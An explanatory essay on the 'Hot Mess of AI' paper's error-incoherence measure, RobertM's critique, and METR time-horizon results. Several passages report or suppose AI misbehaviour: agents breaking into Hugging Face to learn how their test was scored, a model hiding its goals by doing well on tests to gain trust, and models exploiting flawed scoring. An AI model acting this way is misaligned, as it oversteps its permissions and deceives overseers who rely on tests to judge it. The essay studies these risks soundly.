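| 0 or 2, equally often | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first system always misses the right answer by 2 in the same direction, so its squared error is 4, all of it from bias. The second also misses by 2 every time, but its answers average 0, which is the right answer, so it has no bias even though it is never right. The third is right half the time. Its answers average 1, which is 1 away from the right answer, and each answer is 1 away from that average, so bias and variance contribute equally.

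The third system has half as much error as the first but higher error-incoherence. Error-incoherence therefore measures the kind of error a system makes, not the amount. It is also separate from preference coherence, since a model could rank outcomes perfectly consistently and still make a different arithmetic error each time.

To calculate error-incoherence for a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance by the total error, so questions with larger errors count for more. If a model has an error of 4 on one question, all bias, and an error of 1 on another, all variance, its error-incoherence is 1/5, or 20%. Averaging the separate figures for the two questions, 0% and 100%, would give 50%.

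Answers to multiple-choice questions aren't numbers that can be averaged, so the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the options with those of a perfect answer, which would give 100% to the right option. They split the error in several ways and found similar patterns each time.

### What the experiments found

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The first three were among the leading reasoning models in summer 2025, when the team did the research.

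The models took four kinds of test:

- GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.
- MMLU, the general-knowledge test that Mazeika and colleagues used to measure capability.
- SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and automatic tests check the result.
- Questions about the model's own attitudes, such as how it feels about being disconnected.

The team collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For the science and knowledge questions, they used ten sets of worked examples and ran the model three times with each.

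#### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions the model took.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the whole pattern. To check this, the team split the attempts at each science question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. They found the same with the software tasks.

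This rules out the simplest explanation, that some questions are harder than others. But a long argument may make more of the options look plausible than a short one, whoever is arguing. If so, the result may reflect the questions more than the models. It would still be useful to know that a model that has reasoned for unusually long is less likely to make the same mistake if asked again.

By contrast, telling a model to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. A model that reasons at length because it was told to is probably having less trouble with the problem than one that needed that length to reach an answer.

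When repeatedly asked the same question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between options A and B on almost every attempt. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because it was among the most variable. But anyone who asked only once would have got a clear statement of Claude's attitude, and asking again would probably have produced the opposite one.

#### Larger models

Larger Qwen3 models got more MMLU questions right at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence was also lower on easy questions, but it tended to be higher on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 models showed no rise in error-incoherence with size on the hardest questions. The length of a model's reasoning predicted its error-incoherence better than its size did.

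The fall on easy questions could be partly an artefact, because the calculation assumes that the answer key contains no mistakes. If the key is wrong about a question, a model that gives the correct answer every time will appear to make a perfectly consistent error. Such questions would make up a larger share of the apparent error for a model that gets almost everything else right.

The team also trained small networks, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface by taking small steps downhill. After training on thousands of the program's runs, each network had to descend on its own, starting each step where its previous one had ended.

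Larger networks finished closer to the bottom, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

The networks always chose the most likely next step, so a network would take the same path each time it started from the same point. The variance came from comparing journeys that began in different places. The result shows that larger networks' remaining errors differed more from place to place, but not that the networks would act differently if they repeated a journey.

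#### Pooled answers

Averaging several answers reduces variance because errors in different directions partly cancel. Hägele and colleagues had o4-mini answer each science question 320 times and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same, so error-incoherence fell as the groups got larger.

The third system in the table above shows why. Averaging ten of its answers each time reduces the variance from 1 to 0.1 but leaves the squared bias at 1. Its error falls from 2 to 1.1, and its error-incoherence falls from 50% to about 9%. Averaging more answers will never bring the error below 1, because the average answer is still 1 away from the right one.

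Pooling can't help with the first system, since it gives the same wrong answer every time. Pooling is also hard to use when a model acts in the world. An operator can ask a model for ten diagnoses and compare them before acting on any, but an action such as deleting a database takes effect the first time the model does it.

### Criticism of the measure

Hägele and colleagues think their results suggest that future AIs will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, so the plant melts down. On LessWrong, RobertM argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the experiments don't support this picture.

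#### The amount of error

RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence would be almost 1 even though it would make hardly any errors, and he asks why that score should reassure anyone. One of the paper's authors replied that this would be a much better position to be in, because any remaining bad behaviour would be less likely to be consistent across time or between copies of the model.

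The reply has some force for harms that take months of coordinated work. But a high score can also just mean that a model succeeds more often. Suppose a model passes a certain software test in a share *p* of its attempts, and count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The target is 1, and the model's average result is *p*. Its error is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)², and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so

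error-incoherence = *p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*) = *p*.

On a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the success rate. If a model's success rate rises from 50% to 95%, its error falls from 50% to 5%, and its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 95%. Across many tests, error-incoherence and the success rate can differ, because a test that the model always fails adds error but no variance.

This doesn't explain the finding about longer reasoning, because accuracy was about the same for shorter and longer attempts at the same question, and models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest. But it is a reason not to treat a rise in error-incoherence as a sign that a model is getting worse.

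Error-incoherence can also be low when a model's behaviour is inconsistent. A model that wrote a different broken program every time would have an error-incoherence of 0 if every program failed the test, because the outcome was always the same. Hägele and colleagues reduce this problem by recording which of several tests each code repair passes, but two repairs that fail the same tests can still be very different.

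#### The word "coherence"

RobertM's second objection is that most people use "incoherent" for muddled or self-defeating behaviour, which the experiments didn't measure. By their measure, a broken model that gave the same answer to every question would be perfectly coherent. One of his readers recalled a 1976 essay about AI researchers who name something in a program after a human trait and then claim to have discovered facts about the trait.

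The authors accepted part of this. One of them wrote that calling the property "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. He noted that they hadn't studied how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with one another. A model could, for example, pick a different wrong plan each time and still follow each one to the end.

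Hägele and colleagues then changed the wording of *The Hot Mess of AI* and their blog post about it. In an earlier abstract, they wrote that models become more incoherent the longer they reason and act. They now write that the models' failures become more incoherent, and they call the measure "error-incoherence". In the blog post, they had presented their results as evidence that future failures might resemble industrial accidents, and now call them "a piece of evidence". They also replaced a claim that scale doesn't imply "supercoherence" with one about errors only, and added a paragraph about the method's limits. But they still conclude in the paper's abstract that AIs are less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal.

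#### Size and superintelligence

RobertM also disputes the paper's conclusion about larger models. He reads most of the experiments as showing that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as model size increased. In Gemma, it fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. He thinks the rises in Qwen3 look like noise.

One of the authors replied that the 2023 survey and the imitation experiment show a clear link between intelligence and incoherence, and that only the results for language models are mixed. RobertM's argument is stronger, because the survey records the opinions of 11 people and the imitation experiment compares different starting points. The mixed results for language models are the most direct evidence, and the revised blog post also describes the relationship as inconsistent.

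Even a clear trend in small networks might not apply to a superintelligence. RobertM distinguishes errors that come from lack of ability from errors that come from pursuing a different goal. A small network misses the bottom of the bowl because it is bad at the task, not because it has a different goal. The lower bias of larger networks is therefore little evidence about whether capable machines will have the wrong goals.

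The author who replied thinks that trends measured in small systems often continue in large ones, and expects these trends to predict superintelligent behaviour better than thought experiments do. Such trends have predicted models' total error well. It's less clear that they can predict how the error divides between bias and variance, since the direction of that trend already depends on the experiment.

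The paper also gives a theoretical reason for expecting incoherence. A language model is a system whose state changes from word to word, and only a tiny fraction of all such systems steadily pursue one objective. RobertM replies with an argument from Claude Opus 4.5 that only a tiny fraction produce grammatical English either, yet training reliably finds some that do. The author agrees, and says the point is that every useful property takes work. But AI companies are working hard to build systems that pursue long tasks to the end. The author answers that the companies are working to reduce error of every kind, and that nobody is trying to change how the remaining error divides between bias and variance.

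#### Hidden goals

RobertM complained that the paper ignores the possibility that a model might deliberately conceal its goals. The author replied that such a model would consistently bring about an outcome people didn't want, so its errors would count as bias.

Errors caused by a hidden goal would count as bias once the model acted on that goal, but tests of chemistry knowledge and software repair might not reveal them. A model trying to gain trust would have good reason to do well on these tests, so its remaining mistakes would be unintentional and might vary a lot. The measure would then accurately describe its mistakes in chemistry but give no information about its hidden goal.

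Still, the experiments are slight evidence that these models hadn't become very good at pursuing a wrong goal. A model that was good at this should usually fail in the same way, but many of the failures in these tests were inconsistent, which suggests that the models were often confused about the task. Hägele and colleagues write, however, that training a model on a badly chosen goal could produce consistent errors, and that researchers should therefore pay relatively more attention to models that exploit flaws in how a task is scored. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, apparently to understand how their test was scored, were closer to exploiting such a flaw than to failing because they got distracted.

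#### Rare failures

Sohl-Dickstein thought in 2023 that incoherence would be unlikely to surprise anyone, because it would be obvious at every stage of development. This is plausible for frequent errors but not for rare ones. If a model does something destructive in one attempt out of 1,000, the chance of seeing no such failure in 30 independent attempts is 0.999³⁰, or about 97%. A consistent error in the same situation would appear on the first attempt. Inconsistent errors may therefore be harder to find in testing, although testers can estimate their frequency by running enough tests.

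### Models that complete longer tasks

Models keep getting better at long tasks, which may seem strange if longer work leads to more inconsistent errors. The best-known evidence of this improvement is METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a human expert, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

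METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and normally runs each one six times. It fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from task length. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, the length at which the model should succeed four times out of five. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these estimates from METR's data as of 6 October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

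| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

The estimates are uncertain because the newest models solve some of METR's hardest tasks, which leaves too few failures to locate their limits. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), David Rein of METR calls the measurement "extremely noisy". In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of about 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

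METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in November 2026. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing a report by The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

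#### Why both findings can be true

A model's time horizon depends on how often it fails, while its error-incoherence depends on whether its failures are alike. Suppose a task has many steps, slips happen at random, and any uncorrected slip ruins the task. If an older model makes an uncorrected slip in 1% of steps, it has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. A newer model that makes one in 0.1% of steps has the same chance of completing 693 steps, so its horizon is ten times longer.

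On the 69-step task, the newer model succeeds about 93% of the time. Error-incoherence, the share of error that is variance, equals the success rate on a single pass-or-fail task. It therefore rises from 50% for the older model to about 93% for the newer one, although both make exactly the same kind of random slip and the newer model is far more reliable.

Hägele and colleagues also compare short and long work by the same model, whereas METR's chart compares older and newer models. A surgeon may improve at every kind of operation over ten years and still have her most variable results in the longest operations.

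Longer horizons may come partly from models correcting their own mistakes. Hägele and colleagues note that variance tends to build up over a series of actions unless something corrects it. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth in horizons mainly to models being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. A programmer who makes a random typing mistake every hour can still finish a month-long project if she tests her code every evening, just as the friend who drives Yudkowsky to the airport can take a wrong turn and still get him there.

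#### What a 50% chance means

A model that succeeds 50% of the time on tasks of a given length can still succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on tasks that take an expert about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

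These figures allow a rough calculation of GPT-5's error-incoherence if we assume that it succeeded half the time on every task in the last group. Its average error would be (0 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or 0.5, and its average variance would be (0 + 0 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.083. Its error-incoherence would be about 17%, with most of the error coming from tasks that it never completed. Someone who had watched GPT-5 try a task several times could usually predict whether it would succeed next time, even though its overall chance of success was about even. But METR's result shows only that GPT-5 failed some tasks every time, and it may have failed them in different ways.

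Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a chart based on 50% success doesn't measure reliability at all, and that reliability has been the main problem with these systems. The 80% figures partly support him. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew almost two and a half times, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 43%. But the confidence intervals overlap so much that this difference may not be real, and METR says the two horizons have grown at very similar rates over the longer run.

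#### Work without a right answer

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, because a computer has to be able to check the results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data about their own use of AI to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. He writes that the length of tasks models could complete with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from the chart predicted. Faisal likewise reports that models still do worse than people on open-ended work that requires judgement.

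Hägele and colleagues face the same limit, since they can't calculate a model's bias without a right answer. For open-ended questions about a model's attitudes, they measured only how much the answers varied. The variance in these answers also generally rose with longer reasoning, but variation isn't always a fault. A novelist who asks a model for thirty possible endings to her book wants them to differ.
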